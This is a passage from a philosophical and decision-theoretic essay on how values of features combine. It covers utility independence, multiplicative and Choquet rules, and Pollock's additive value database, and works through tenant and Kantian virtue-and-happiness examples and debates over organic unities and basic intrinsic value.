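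An attribute is *utility independent* of the others if the agent's preferences between gambles on that attribute alone don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. Suppose the tenant is indifferent, in a dark flat, between 50 decibels of traffic noise for certain and an even gamble between 40 and 65. If noise is utility independent of light, the tenant is also indifferent between them in a bright flat. A sure outcome is a gamble with one result, so utility independence implies preferential independence. The reverse doesn't hold, as Keeney (1976) notes in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*. If two attributes are each utility independent of the other, the agent's utility function is either additive or multiplicative.

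*Additive independence* is stricter still. Consider two gambles:

- an even chance of a flat that is quiet and light or one that is noisy and dark
- an even chance of a flat that is quiet and dark or one that is noisy and light

Both gambles offer a 50 per cent chance of quiet and a 50 per cent chance of light. If the tenant's utilities for quiet and light add, the expected utility of each gamble is half the utility of quiet plus half the utility of light, so the tenant must be indifferent between them. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* states the general result that the utility function for two attributes is additive if and only if the agent is indifferent between the gambles in every pair of this kind.

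### Two attributes that interact

If noise and light are each utility independent of the other, the utility of a flat is:

u = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + k·k1·k2·u1·u2

Here u1 is the flat's noise score, from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best, and u2 is its light score, defined the same way. The flat's overall utility is 0 if both features are at their worst and 1 if both are at their best. The constant k1 is the utility of a flat with the best noise level and the worst light, and k2 is the utility of one with the worst noise level and the best light.

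Keeney (1971) proves this in *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*. The argument has four steps:

1. Since noise is utility independent of light, a change in the light can only stretch or shift the tenant's utility scale for noise. So u(noise, light) = a × u(noise, worst light) + u(worst noise, light), where a depends only on the light.
2. Since light is utility independent of noise, u(noise, light) = b × u(worst noise, light) + u(noise, worst light), where b depends only on the noise.
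3. If we set these two expressions equal and rearrange them, we get (a − 1) / u(worst noise, light) = (b − 1) / u(noise, worst light). The left side depends only on light and the right side only on noise, so both must equal a constant, k.
4. Therefore a = 1 + k × u(worst noise, light). Substituting this into the first expression gives the formula.

We can find k by considering the flat with the best of both, for which u, u1 and u2 are all 1:

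k = (1 − k1 − k2) / (k1·k2)

Suppose k1 is 0.4 and k2 is 0.3. Then k = 0.3 / 0.12 = 2.5, and the product term adds 0.3 when the flat is both quiet and light. The two gambles now have different expected utilities:

Best of both or worst of both: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

Quiet and dark or noisy and light: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35

This tenant prefers the first gamble. No rule that only adds utilities can represent that preference, whatever its weights, because under any such rule the two gambles are equally good.

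When k is positive, as here, the attributes are *complements*, and each is worth more when the other is present. When k is negative, they are *substitutes*. For example, a tenant who mainly wants somewhere to sit outside might give 0.8 to a flat with only a garden and 0.7 to one with only a balcony. Then k is about −0.89, and the tenant prefers an even chance of just the garden or just the balcony (worth 0.75) to an even chance of both or neither (worth 0.5).

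The form with a non-zero k is called multiplicative because we can rewrite it as a product:

1 + k·u = (1 + k·k1·u1) × (1 + k·k2·u2)

For a flat that is both quiet and light, the first tenant's numbers give 3.5 = 2 × 1.75.

### Interaction or attitude to risk?

A preference for the first gamble doesn't prove that quiet and light enhance each other. If we take logarithms of the three numbers in that product, we get 1.25 = 0.69 + 0.56. So we can also describe the tenant as someone who likes taking risks, and for whom quiet is worth 0.69, light is worth 0.56 and the two values add. Both descriptions predict the same choices.

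Abbas gives a similar example with the opposite attitude to risk. Someone values money received this year and next year by discounting next year's amount and adding the two. If their dislike of risk has a common form that economists call exponential, their utility function is a product of one factor for each year. The product comes entirely from their attitude to risk, since the values of the two amounts still add.

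To tell the two explanations apart, we would have to ask the tenant whether going from dark to light is a greater improvement in a quiet flat than in a noisy one. This assumes that such comparisons of strength mean something apart from choices between gambles. Pollock's theory doesn't allow for a separate attitude to risk, so he can accept only the first explanation. If the tenant is rational by Pollock's standard, quiet and light together must cause more liking than the sum of what each causes alone.

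### More than two attributes

For three or more attributes, Keeney's main theorem requires one attribute to be utility independent of all the others and to form a preferentially independent pair with each of them. The utility function is then either additive or multiplicative, and the analyst needs only a scale and a constant for each attribute. If the constants sum to 1, the function is additive. Otherwise it is multiplicative, with an interaction constant k that is positive if they sum to less than 1 and between −1 and 0 if they sum to more than 1. The analyst never has to ask the person to trade off more than two attributes at once.

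Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) applies these results to the development of Mexico City's airports. In 1971, the Mexican Ministry of Public Works had to recommend a strategy for the rest of the century. Keeney, Raiffa and Richard de Neufville worked with the ministry to compare ways of dividing domestic, international and military flights between sites. They assessed a utility function for the country's Director of Airports with six attributes: cost, capacity, safety, noise, access time and social disruption. A second model added less tangible factors, such as political effects and prestige. Keeney reports that the work strongly influenced the ministry's recommendations, but its effect on the final decision was unclear.

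The multiplicative form is restrictive because it has only one k, so either all pairs of attributes are complements or all pairs are substitutes. It doesn't fit a tenant for whom quiet and light are complements but a garden and a balcony are substitutes.

A more general form, called *multilinear*, allows a separate interaction for every group of attributes. It requires each attribute to be utility independent of the rest, and the analyst has to find the utility of every combination of best and worst levels, of which there are 8 for three attributes and 64 for six. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem used this form to measure how safe twenty US Air Force pilots considered landing conditions that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The researchers then gave each pilot forty pairs of conditions, compared the pilot's choices with those the utility function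 implied, and judged the results satisfactory.

Even the multilinear form doesn't fit the tenant who likes a sunny balcony and dislikes a dark one. Under utility independence, light can change how much a balcony matters, but it can't turn the balcony from good to bad.

### Pollock's rule for combining stored values

Pollock's evaluative database can represent such reversals, because the agent stores a separate value for any combination that its other entries would get wrong. His rule for retrieving values, which he calls the "database calculation", works as follows:

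1. If the database has no value for a combination or for any part of it, the combination is worth 0.
2. A stored value for a combination overrides the stored values of any smaller combinations within it.
3. The agent adds up the stored values that have not been overridden.
4. If two of the combinations it is adding share some features, the agent subtracts the value of the shared part, so as not to count it twice. If three share a part, the agent adds that part back once, and so on.

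Suppose an agent's database gives 5 to eating ice cream, 1 to eating a pickle, and 3 to going for a walk. It also gives −2 to eating a pickle and then ice cream, because the pickle ruins the ice cream. What is an afternoon with all three worth? The entry for the combination overrides the separate entries for ice cream and pickle, but nothing overrides the walk:

Pickle, then ice cream, and a walk: −2 + 3 = 1

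Simple addition would have given 5 + 1 + 3 = 9.

The fourth part of the rule matters when stored combinations overlap. Suppose a keen gardener gives 4 to a garden, 7 to quiet with a garden, and 6 to a garden with light. The database has no value for all three features together. Both combinations include the garden, so the agent subtracts its value once:

Quiet, garden and light: 7 + 6 − 4 = 9

In letters, if V(AB) = 7, V(BC) = 6 and V(B) = 4, then V(ABC) = 9.

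The rule amounts to assuming that any interaction the agent hasn't stored is zero. The interaction between two features is the value of the pair minus the values of the two features alone. The interaction among three features is the value of the trio minus both the three separate values and the three pairwise interactions. Suppose the gardener also values quiet alone at 2 and light alone at 1.

| Component | Calculation | Contribution |
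|---|---|---|
| Quiet, garden and light separately | 2 + 4 + 1 | 7 |
| Interaction of quiet and garden | 7 − 2 − 4 | 1 |
| Interaction of garden and light | 6 − 4 − 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of quiet and light | not stored | 0 |
| Interaction of all three | not stored | 0 |
| Total | | 9 |

The total is again 9. It would be 9 whatever quiet and light were worth alone, because a higher value for either one would reduce its interaction with the garden by the same amount. Likewise, for any number of features, subtracting the overlaps counts each stored interaction exactly once and treats every interaction without an entry as zero.

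Four entries are enough for the tenant who dislikes dark balconies: 6 for quiet, 4 for light, −1 for a balcony and 7 for light with a balcony. From these, the rule produces values of 13, 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 0 and −1 for the eight combinations of the three features. These values order the combinations exactly as the tenant ranks them.

The rule is much less efficient for an agent whose values multiply. Suppose each feature is worth 1 alone, and each additional feature doubles the value of what is already there and adds 1, as in a multiplicative function where k is 1. Storing values for single features and pairs isn't enough:

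| Number of features | Actual value | Value from Pollock's rule, with only single features and pairs stored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 55 |

The database would need 1,023 entries to value every combination of ten features correctly, while an agent using the multiplicative rule would need only ten values and k.

### Why should addition be the default?

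The rule saves space only if most values combine this way. Pollock defends that assumption by appealing to how we reason about causes. A feature changes situation-liking through particular causal processes. For instance, a quiet street lets the tenant sleep well, which makes the tenant more cheerful.

According to Pollock, we presume that one thing doesn't cause another unless we have a reason to think it does, so a feature with no entry counts as 0. We also presume that a causal process that operates in one situation will still operate when we add something to it. Someone who knows that coffee wakes them up at home expects it to wake them up on a train. We drop either presumption when we have better information, and what we know about a more specific situation takes priority, so a stored value for a combination overrides the values of its parts.

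Pollock reasons that if quiet and light each start their own processes and these all continue, the total effect on liking is the sum of their effects. Any process that quiet and light share counts only once. He compares this to the area that two surfaces cover together, which is the sum of their areas minus the overlap.

An agent can hardly avoid presuming something like this, that causes keep operating in new situations, because otherwise it couldn't predict what would happen in them. But this doesn't guarantee that the causes' effects add. Two radiators can both keep heating a room, yet the second may add little to the tenant's comfort once the first has made the room warm. Causal reasoning alone therefore doesn't establish Pollock's assumption that situation-liking comes in quantities that sum, as masses do.

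A further difficulty is that two features can produce value through the same process. A garden and a balcony may both please the tenant by giving them somewhere to sit outside. The descriptions "has a garden" and "has a balcony" have no part in common, so Pollock's rule subtracts nothing and counts the pleasure of sitting outside twice. The opposite mistake, leaving value out, occurs when two features together start a process that neither starts alone, as when a balcony and sunlight make it possible to grow tomatoes.

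Under Pollock's own definition of value, features can also interact when their causes don't interfere with each other. If quiet raises the tenant's liking by 2 points, as before, it is worth 4 point-years with a two-year lease and 8 with a four-year lease. The longer lease doubles the value of quiet without interfering with how quiet pleases the tenant. Pollock can handle this by making the entry for quiet a formula, "2 × the number of years", but the agent would still have to know that the length of the lease matters.

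The default is also risky because the agent can't tell from its database alone why a combination is missing. Pollock says that the agent may have left it out because the rule already gives the right value, or because the agent doesn't know the value. For example, a patient who has taken two medicines together without harm and a patient who has only taken them separately could have identical databases, but only the second has reason to ask a doctor before combining them.

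Finally, the causal argument applies only to values that derive from effects on situation-liking. If the woman who wants her letters burned values this in its own right, the persistence of causal processes gives her no reason to add its value to the value of other things. For values like hers, we have to consider separately the possibility of what the philosopher G. E. Moore called "organic unities."

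### Priorities, thresholds and worst features

An agent can also combine features without adding or multiplying their values. *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives* (MacCrimmon 1968) surveys methods for choosing between complex options, such as weapon systems. Besides additive weighting, these include giving some features strict priority over others, setting minimum thresholds, and judging an option by its worst feature.

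Under *strict priority*, also called lexicographic preference, a feature matters only when options tie on every more important feature. If the tenant considers only yes-or-no features and there is no uncertainty, strict priority is a special case of addition. With values of 8 for quiet, 4 for light, 2 for a garden and 1 for a balcony, quiet outweighs the other three together, light outweighs a garden and a balcony together, and a garden outweighs a balcony.

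No such numbers exist when the most important feature varies continuously. Suppose the tenant always prefers the quieter of two flats, however small the difference, and prefers a flat with a garden only when the noise is exactly equal. Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof that no real-valued utility function can represent preferences of this kind:

1. Suppose there is such a function. At each level of noise, a flat with a garden has a higher utility than one without, so there is an interval between the two numbers.
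2. A flat that is even slightly quieter and has no garden must have a higher utility than the noisier flat with a garden. The intervals for different levels of noise therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval on the number line contains a rational number, which is a number we can write as a fraction. So each level of noise has a rational number of its own.
4. But we can put the rational numbers in a numbered list, and we can't do this with all the levels of a continuous quantity. There are too many levels of noise for each to have its own rational number, so the function can't exist.

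The proof works even if the second feature has only two levels. The tenant can still be consistent, but we need to give each flat two numbers and compare them in order. If the tenant measured noise only to the nearest decibel, one number per flat would be enough, because an agent with complete and consistent preferences over a list of options always has a utility function.

Uncertainty brings the problem back even for yes-or-no features, because probability is continuous. Suppose the tenant can have a dark flat that is certain to be quiet or a light flat with a 99 per cent chance of being quiet. If quiet is worth 8 and light 4, the dark flat is worth 8 and the light flat 11.92. But a tenant who refuses to give up any chance of quiet for light would take the dark flat. Giving light a lower positive value doesn't solve the problem, since the light flat would still score higher if the loss in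 the chance of quiet were small enough.

Few people would live in a dark flat to avoid a difference in noise that they can't hear. Treating small differences as ties avoids this, but it can make preferences circular. Suppose a tenant ignores noise differences of less than 3 decibels and chooses the lighter flat in those cases.

| Flat | Noise | Light |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 decibels | dark |
| B | 42 decibels | medium |
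| C | 44 decibels | bright |

The tenant prefers B to A and C to B, because in each pair the preferred flat is brighter and the difference in noise is too small to count. But A is 4 decibels quieter than C, so the tenant prefers A to C. Fishburn (1976) discusses thresholds as one source of such cycles. He studies "noncompensatory" preferences, which depend on which attributes favour each option but not on how much they favour it. Noncompensatory preferences that meet his strictest ordering condition must have the structure of strict priority.

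A *threshold rule* sets a minimum standard for each feature and accepts any option that meets them all. A tenant might require a rent of at most £1,000, noise of at most 50 decibels and a walk of at most 15 minutes. The rule is easy to apply and needs no common scale for the three features, but it rejects a flat at £600 and 51 decibels, and it doesn't rank the flats that pass. The features also interact in an extreme way. If we give 1 to an acceptable flat and 0 to any other, a flat that meets only one or two of the requirements gets 0. The tenant could use thresholds to make a shortlist and then add values to choose from it. MacCrimmon concludes that combining methods is often more feasible than using a single one.

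A *worst-feature rule*, or maximin, ranks options by their lowest score. A flat that scores 9 for quiet and 3 for light loses to one that scores 4 for both. A tenant using this rule must be able to judge whether a flat's noise is worse than its darkness, so the scores need a common order. They don't need a common unit, because the rule never adds them. The disadvantage is that an improvement can't raise an option's ranking unless it improves the worst feature.

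### The Choquet integral

The *Choquet integral* includes weighted averages and worst-feature rules as special cases. It gives a weight to every set of features, with a weight of 1 for the full set. Adding a feature to a set can't lower its weight, but a pair's weight can be more or less than the sum of the two features' weights.

Suppose a flat scores 0.8 for quiet and 0.5 for light. The weights are 0.4 for quiet, 0.3 for light and 1 for the pair. We start with the lowest score, 0.5. Both features reach it, so we multiply it by the weight of the pair. Only quiet reaches the remaining 0.3, so we multiply that by the weight of quiet:

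Value of the flat: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62

With more features, we continue upwards in the same way, at each level using the weight of the set of features that reach it. If the separate weights were 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1, the flat would score 0.68, the ordinary weighted average. It would score 0.5, the value of its worst feature alone, if both weights were 0, and 0.8, the value of its best feature alone, if both were 1.

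This flexibility requires many weights. Ten features have 1,022 sets that need one, not counting the empty set and the full set. Allowing interactions only between pairs reduces this to 55 values. If the features are yes-or-no, the result is then the same as under Pollock's rule with entries only for single features and pairs. When features come in levels, the Choquet integral also needs a common scale, on which a score of 0.5 for quiet is as good as a score of 0.5 for light. The multiplicative rule doesn't need a common scale, since its constants convert one scale into the other.

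The weights 0.4 and 0.3 equal the constants k1 and k2 in the earlier example, and the interaction between quiet and light is 0.3 in both examples. The multiplicative rule multiplies this interaction by the product of the two scores, while the Choquet integral multiplies it by the lower score. This difference can change which flat is better. Suppose flat D scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.2 for light, and flat E scores 0.5 for both.

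| Rule | Flat D | Flat E | Better flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | D |
| Multiplicative rule, with k = 2.5 | 0.474 | 0.425 | D |
| Choquet integral | 0.48 | 0.50 | E |
| Worst feature | 0.2 | 0.5 | E |
| Threshold of 0.4 for each feature | fails | passes | E |
| Strict priority for quiet | 0.9 for quiet | 0.5 for quiet | D |

The multiplicative rule and the Choquet integral give the same value to any flat that has only the best or worst level of each feature. To find out which one describes a tenant, we would have to ask the tenant about flats with levels in between, such as D and E.

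## Can a whole be worth more or less than the sum of its features?

An interaction term records that quiet and light are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, but it doesn't explain why. Sometimes the explanation is causal, as when sunlight makes a balcony good for growing tomatoes. Moore thought that a whole could be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, even ignoring everything the parts cause. If he was right, people can't safely add the values of things they want in their own right, such as the burning of a packet of letters.

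### Organic unities

An *organic unity* is a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. One of Moore's examples, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), is a person's awareness of something beautiful. As Heathwood (2013) explains in *Organic Unities*, Moore thought that a beautiful object nobody sees and bare consciousness each have little intrinsic value, but that a person's consciousness of the beautiful object is worth far more than the two combined.

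Moore also discusses punishment. A wrongdoer's wickedness and suffering are both bad. If the wickedness is worth −10 and the suffering −4, their sum is −14. But Moore held that adding the suffering can make the whole less bad than the wickedness alone, so the whole might be worth −8.

Malicious pleasure is an example of a whole that is worth less than the sum of its features. Suppose one person's suffering is worth −5 and an onlooker's pleasure in it is worth 3. If the values simply added, the total would be −2, and the onlooker's pleasure would make the situation better. Moore rejected this conclusion, as Franz Brentano had before him, and most people would agree that the pleasure doesn't improve matters.

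Some other examples are weaker. Some philosophers think improvement over time adds to a life's value, beyond the value of its days, and others say the same of variety. Heathwood mentions the reply that improvement and variety usually have good effects. A monotonous life is boring, for example, and we may be responding to the boredom even when we are asked to ignore it. This reply doesn't work as well for malicious pleasure, because we can suppose that the victim never finds out and the onlooker never acts on the feeling.

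Philosophers often discuss a case they attribute to Immanuel Kant, in which happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. Suppose the four possible lives have these values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 10 | 2 |
| Vicious | −8 | −1 |

Happiness adds 8 to the virtuous life and takes 7 away from the vicious one, so no single number for happiness fits both.

The philosopher W. D. Ross makes the same point with two people, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. In the first world, the good person is happy and the bad person is unhappy. In the second, the good person is unhappy and the bad person is happy. Each world contains one good person, one bad person, one happy person and one unhappy person, so fixed values for these features would make the worlds equally good. Ross judged the first world better. The values in the table give the same ranking,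 with 10 − 1 = 9 for the first world and 2 − 8 = −6 for the second. This comparison is like the pair of gambles that tests for additive independence, because only the pairing of the features changes.

Moore and Kant would explain the case differently. Moore thought that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic properties, so happiness must be worth the same in everyone, and the difference must lie in the whole. Kant held that happiness is good only in someone with a good will. On his view, a life could still be worth the sum of what its parts are worth in that life. But on either view, an agent can't store one number for happiness and add it wherever happiness occurs.

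### The additive fallacy

An obvious way to find out what a feature is worth is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels used this method to challenge the common view that active euthanasia (killing) is worse than passive euthanasia (letting someone die). He imagines a man who drowns his innocent cousin. In a second case, the man sets out to do the same, finds the cousin already drowning, and lets him die. The man seems to act just as badly in both cases. Rachels concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself, and therefore none in euthanasia.

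In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) objects that such arguments assume a feature makes the same contribution everywhere. If contributions can vary, the difference between killing and letting die might not matter in the case of the cousins but still matter in a hospital. Someone who looked only at the vicious people in our table would find that happiness makes a life worse by 7, but would be wrong to expect the same for virtuous people.

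Kagan's criticism applies to both sides of the debate. A pair of cases in which killing seems worse than letting die doesn't prove that killing is always worse. Nor does the criticism show that active euthanasia is worse than passive euthanasia. Anyone who thinks so still has to explain why the difference matters in euthanasia but not in the case of the cousins. One possibility is that the man's murderous intention, which is the same in both of Rachels's cases, is so bad that we hardly notice anything else.

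### Were the features wrongly chosen?

Schwarz replies that we have left a feature out of the Kantian case. Besides virtue and happiness, Kant presumably cares about whether people get what they deserve, and the virtuous deserve happiness while the vicious don't. In a more ordinary example from Schwarz, someone likes cycling and likes listening to music but dislikes doing both at once, because they can't focus on either. This person also cares about being able to focus.

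If we count desert as a feature, we can reproduce the four values in the table by addition:

| Life | Virtue or vice | Happiness | Getting what one deserves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 2 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | −8.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −8 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −8.5 | 0 | 7.5 | −1 |

We could have matched any four totals this way, because we were free to choose four numbers (for virtue, vice, happiness and desert), so the match isn't really a success for addition. The three features also aren't independent. Once we know whether someone is virtuous and whether they are happy, we know whether they have what they deserve. So we can never change one feature while keeping the other two fixed. Keeling notes in *A dilemma for reasons additivity* that separability is trivial in such cases.

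We get a stricter test if we use only virtue and desert, which are independent of each other. The ranking of the four lives passes this test, because getting what one deserves improves both a virtuous life (from 2 to 10) and a vicious one (from −8 to −1), and virtue is better than vice whether or not people get what they deserve. The values are also nearly additive, since desert adds 8 in one case and 7 in the other. They would be exactly additive if the vicious and unhappy life were worth 0 instead of −1. We have replaced happiness, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad, with desert, which is always good by about the same amount.

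Choosing different features doesn't always make values add. The philosopher Graham Oddie considers the view that only being both virtuous and happy has any special value. Suppose a life with both virtue and happiness is worth 10, while lives with only virtue, only happiness, or neither are each worth 0. There are only three ways to describe these four lives using two independent yes-or-no features. In each, the best life matches two of the other lives on one feature each and matches the third on neither. If values add, the best life and the one it matches on neither feature must together be worth as much as the other two. But 10 + 0 is not 0 + 0, so the values don't add under any pair of independent features.

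Schwarz's last resort is to give basic value only to the complete combination, which makes additivity compatible with any values. Schwarz accepts this, and describes additivity as a constraint on how we should think about value rather than a substantive hypothesis. On this view, when the values of the features don't add up to the value of the whole, we should look for what we have missed. That may be good advice, but if we follow it, finding an additive description is no evidence that someone values features one by one.

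Redescription is informative when the new feature predicts preferences in other cases. If the cyclist dislikes music because it spoils their focus, they should dislike audiobooks on a bike too, and they may not mind music while ironing. If the tenant really wants "somewhere sunny to sit", that explains why a balcony is good in a light flat and predicts that they would also like a sunny roof terrace. A feature we invent to fit one combination predicts nothing new, and it takes up as much memory as an entry for that combination.

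Schwarz's argument also relies on solvability, which can fail, as we saw. In 2023, a reader commented on Schwarz's post that solvability is doubtful for features like desert. Suppose a single feature specifies both how happy a person is and whether they deserve it, and the happiness of the deserving always matters more. For example, the happiness of the deserving might contribute between 5 and 10, and that of the undeserving between −1 and 1. If we need a contribution of 3 to make two outcomes equal in value, no level of the feature provides it.

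The reader suggests filling the gap with extra outcomes, deriving additive values for the larger set, and then discarding the extras. Schwarz agrees that the problem may not be serious, since people who are partly deserving, for example, might fill the gap. But someone who draws a sharp line between the deserving and the undeserving has nothing to fill it with, so we would have to check directly whether that person's values are additive.

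### Adding without counting twice

Schwarz credits the Kantian example to the philosopher Campbell Brown, who argues that the importance of additivity depends on what we take the parts of a whole to be. The simplest version of additivity applies to any two facts X and Y:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

This has an absurd consequence, which Oddie also noticed. Let Y be the same fact as X. "She is happy and she is happy" tells us no more than "she is happy", so:

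v(X) = v(X and X) = v(X) + v(X)

Only 0 equals twice itself, so everything is worth 0.

The formula fails because it counts the same thing twice, which also happens when X and Y are different. Brown treats one fact as part of another if it must hold whenever the other does. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" then share a part, "she is virtuous or happy", and simple addition counts this part twice. Brown's corrected version adds only what is left of Y once we have counted X:

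v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(if X, then Y)

"If X, then Y" means only that we don't have X without Y. If we give a value of 0 to statements that are true whatever happens, we can also write the rule as a subtraction:

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y) − v(X or Y)

Pollock's database calculation makes a similar subtraction when two stored combinations share a feature. But it treats "quiet" and "light" as having nothing in common, whereas for Brown they share the part "quiet or light".

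The corrected rule is compatible with the Kantian case. To see why, we can break the four lives into the smallest possible pieces of information, each of which rules out just one life. A person is virtuous and happy exactly when the three pieces that rule out the other lives are all true. We can work out what the pieces are worth in three steps:

1. The four lives have a total value of 10 + 2 − 8 − 1 = 3.
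2. Each piece is part of three lives, so this total counts every piece three times. The four pieces are therefore worth 3 / 3 = 1 altogether.
3. Each life contains every piece except the one that rules it out. That piece is therefore worth 1 minus the value of the life.

| Life | Value | Value of the piece that rules it out | Sum of the other three pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 10 | −9 | −1 + 9 + 2 = 10 |
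| Virtuous and unhappy | 2 | −1 | −9 + 9 + 2 = 2 |
| Vicious and happy | −8 | 9 | −9 − 1 + 2 = −8 |
| Vicious and unhappy | −1 | 2 | −9 − 1 + 9 = −1 |

The pieces also give us values for virtue and happiness. "Virtuous" rules out the two vicious lives, so it is worth 9 + 2 = 11. "Happy" rules out the two unhappy lives, so it is worth −1 + 2 = 1. Their shared part, "virtuous or happy", rules out only the vicious and unhappy life and is worth 2. The rule then gives the right value for the life that is both:

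Virtuous and happy: 11 + 1 − 2 = 10

The same method works for any finite number of lives and any values we give them, so corrected additivity places no constraint on what wholes are worth, apart from requiring a ratio scale. It doesn't support Rachels's kind of argument either, because happiness adds the part "if virtuous, then happy" for a virtuous person and "if vicious, then happy" for a vicious one. These parts can have different values.

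Some philosophers also think that the values of a fact and its opposite must cancel out, so that if happiness is worth 5, its absence is worth −5. Together with corrected additivity, this implies that the values of all the wholes sum to 0. But we can always satisfy this condition by subtracting the average, here 0.75, from each whole's value. The four lives are then worth 9.25, 1.25, −8.75 and −1.75, and the differences between them stay the same.

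A defender of addition could object that we chose values for the pieces to fit the values of the lives, whereas the values of parts are supposed to explain the values of wholes. Brown replies that this explanatory claim is significant but very implausible, because the smallest pieces contain the least information and we should evaluate things on the basis of more information. This is a good reason to deny that anyone has a basic value for "not both virtuous and happy", but a weaker objection to basic values for quiet and light, which carry more information than the smallest pieces.

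Brown concludes that additivity matters only where parts can exist on their own, as a pedal can without a bicycle. An artist who likes only one part of a painting might crop the rest, so it makes sense to ask what that part is worth alone. In such cases, the values of the parts often don't add up to the value of the whole, since a painting may be good because of a contrast between its halves. But a feature like virtue can't occur alone, because a virtuous person is also either happy or not. Only complete outcomes can occur, so Brown thinks that only their values matter in practice.

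Suppose we could make someone happy but don't know whether they are virtuous. We would gain 8 if they are and lose 7 if they aren't, so we should do it if the probability that they are virtuous is above 7/15, or about 47 per cent. We can calculate this from the values of the four lives, without assigning a separate value to happiness.

The values of parts still matter to an agent that can't store a value for every whole. Brown's pieces don't help such an agent, because there are as many of them as there are outcomes. So the claim that values add rules out almost nothing if we can choose any parts we like, but it rules out a great deal if the parts must be few.

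### Which values should we count?

Anyone who adds intrinsic values has to say which parts of a whole to count, because a pair of goods is itself a part. Gilbert Harman drew attention to this problem in 1967 and suggested that some things have *basic intrinsic value*, from which we can calculate other intrinsic values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harman gave no precise account of basic intrinsic value and could not think of a way to show that adding basic values gives the others.

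We can also count too much by describing one thing in several ways. Perrine (2023), in *Towards an Account of Basic Final Value*, imagines George enjoying his favourite beer after a hard day's work. Three facts are then true:

- George experiences some pleasure.
- George experiences some pleasure in his beer.
- George experiences a great deal of pleasure in his beer.

All three facts seem good, but there is only one episode of pleasure. If it is worth 10, counting it under each description wrongly gives 30. The same mistake would exaggerate the value of pouring the beer, since all three facts are among its effects.

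Warren Quinn (1974) proposed that basic value belongs to logically simple facts that place a particular individual at some point on a relevant dimension, such as happiness or wisdom. Perrine objects that Quinn doesn't explain what makes a dimension relevant, so the account doesn't prevent us from counting all three facts about George. The account also excludes combinations such as "happy and deserving of it", which may be what has basic value if desert matters.

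In *Basic Intrinsic Value*, Feldman (2000) describes basic facts without defining them. On this account, each attributes a core valuable property to something and contains all the essential information and nothing extraneous. No organic unity can defeat the value of such a fact, and the value of a whole world is the sum of the basic values in it. Perrine asks what the "essential" information is essential for. If the answer is "for having basic value", the description is circular.

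On Michael Zimmerman's simpler test, a fact has basic value if it has intrinsic value and none of its parts does. As Heathwood explains, this gives supporters of addition a reply to the example of malicious pleasure. Zimmerman holds that the bare fact that someone is pleased is too unspecific to have any value, but the fact that someone is pleased by another person's suffering is specific enough, and it is bad. The pleasure therefore adds no positive value, so the sum is no longer too high.

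However, Zimmerman's test requires us to deny that some apparently good things have any value. Suppose that Carla courageously defends an innocent person, and that this fact has basic value. The less specific fact that Carla did something virtuous is part of it. Perrine argues in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value* that the less specific fact is surely good too. But if it is, the original fact has a valuable part, so by Zimmerman's test it can't have basic value.

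Noah Lemos raises a related problem, which Perrine also discusses. Suppose Anita maliciously causes Joseph great pain. On Zimmerman's view, neither "Carla did something virtuous" nor "Anita did something vicious" has any value. We would then have no reason to prefer the first to the second, which is hard to believe.

Zimmerman could answer that "something virtuous" might be a brave rescue or the prompt payment of an electricity bill, which are not equally valuable. Perrine replies that the fact can still have a value within a range. If virtuous acts are worth between 1 and 20 and vicious acts between −20 and −1, we can prefer the virtuous act without knowing what it was. I see no flaw in this reply as long as the two ranges don't overlap.

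Perrine's own account keeps Feldman's idea of the right amount of information but explains it in terms of fitting attitudes. A description contains too little information if adding something would change how it is fitting to feel. "Some pleasure in his beer" contains too little because learning that the pleasure was great makes a stronger response fitting. A description contains too much information if we could drop something without changing how it is fitting to feel, as with "a great deal of pleasure in his beer on a Tuesday". The facts with basic value are those that attribute a property with the right amount of information and have no smaller part that does so. So if the third fact about George has basic value, the other two don't.

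Some philosophers think that true belief and knowledge are each good in their own right, but neither Zimmerman's account nor Perrine's allows both to have basic value. Anyone who knows something also has a true belief. If true belief is valuable, then knowledge has a valuable part, so on Zimmerman's account it can't have basic value. On Perrine's account, knowledge can't have basic value if true belief already contains the right amount of information. If true belief contains too little, then true belief can't have basic value.

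Perrine's test also changes how we should describe the Kantian case. Learning that a happy person is vicious may change how it is fitting to feel about their happiness. If so, basic value attaches to happiness and character together, and we have no separate value for happiness to add. But the test doesn't limit how much a basic fact can contain. If the value of a balcony depends on the light, the value of a sunny balcony depends on the view, and so on, the basic fact could grow to include the whole outcome. How soon this stops depends on what the person values, and we can't learn that from a definition of basic value.

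### Do reasons add up?

Philosophers have a similar dispute about reasons for action. People talk of weighing the reasons for and against an act. On the additive model, we should do it if the reasons for it have the greater total weight.

Some apparent counterexamples can be answered in the same way as the Kantian case. In John Horty's example, heat and rain are each a reason not to go for a run, but together they are a weaker reason, because rain makes the heat less unpleasant. A defender of addition can say that the real reason not to run is how unpleasant it would be, and that heat and rain matter only because they affect this.

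Keeling thinks that a different pair of cases is harder to explain away:

- A witness should testify to having seen the defendant plotting against the state only if this would be both honest and just.
- You promised your grandmother that you would give money to homeless people if you could afford to, and you pass someone who needs it. You should give if it would keep your promise, if it would be kind, or both.

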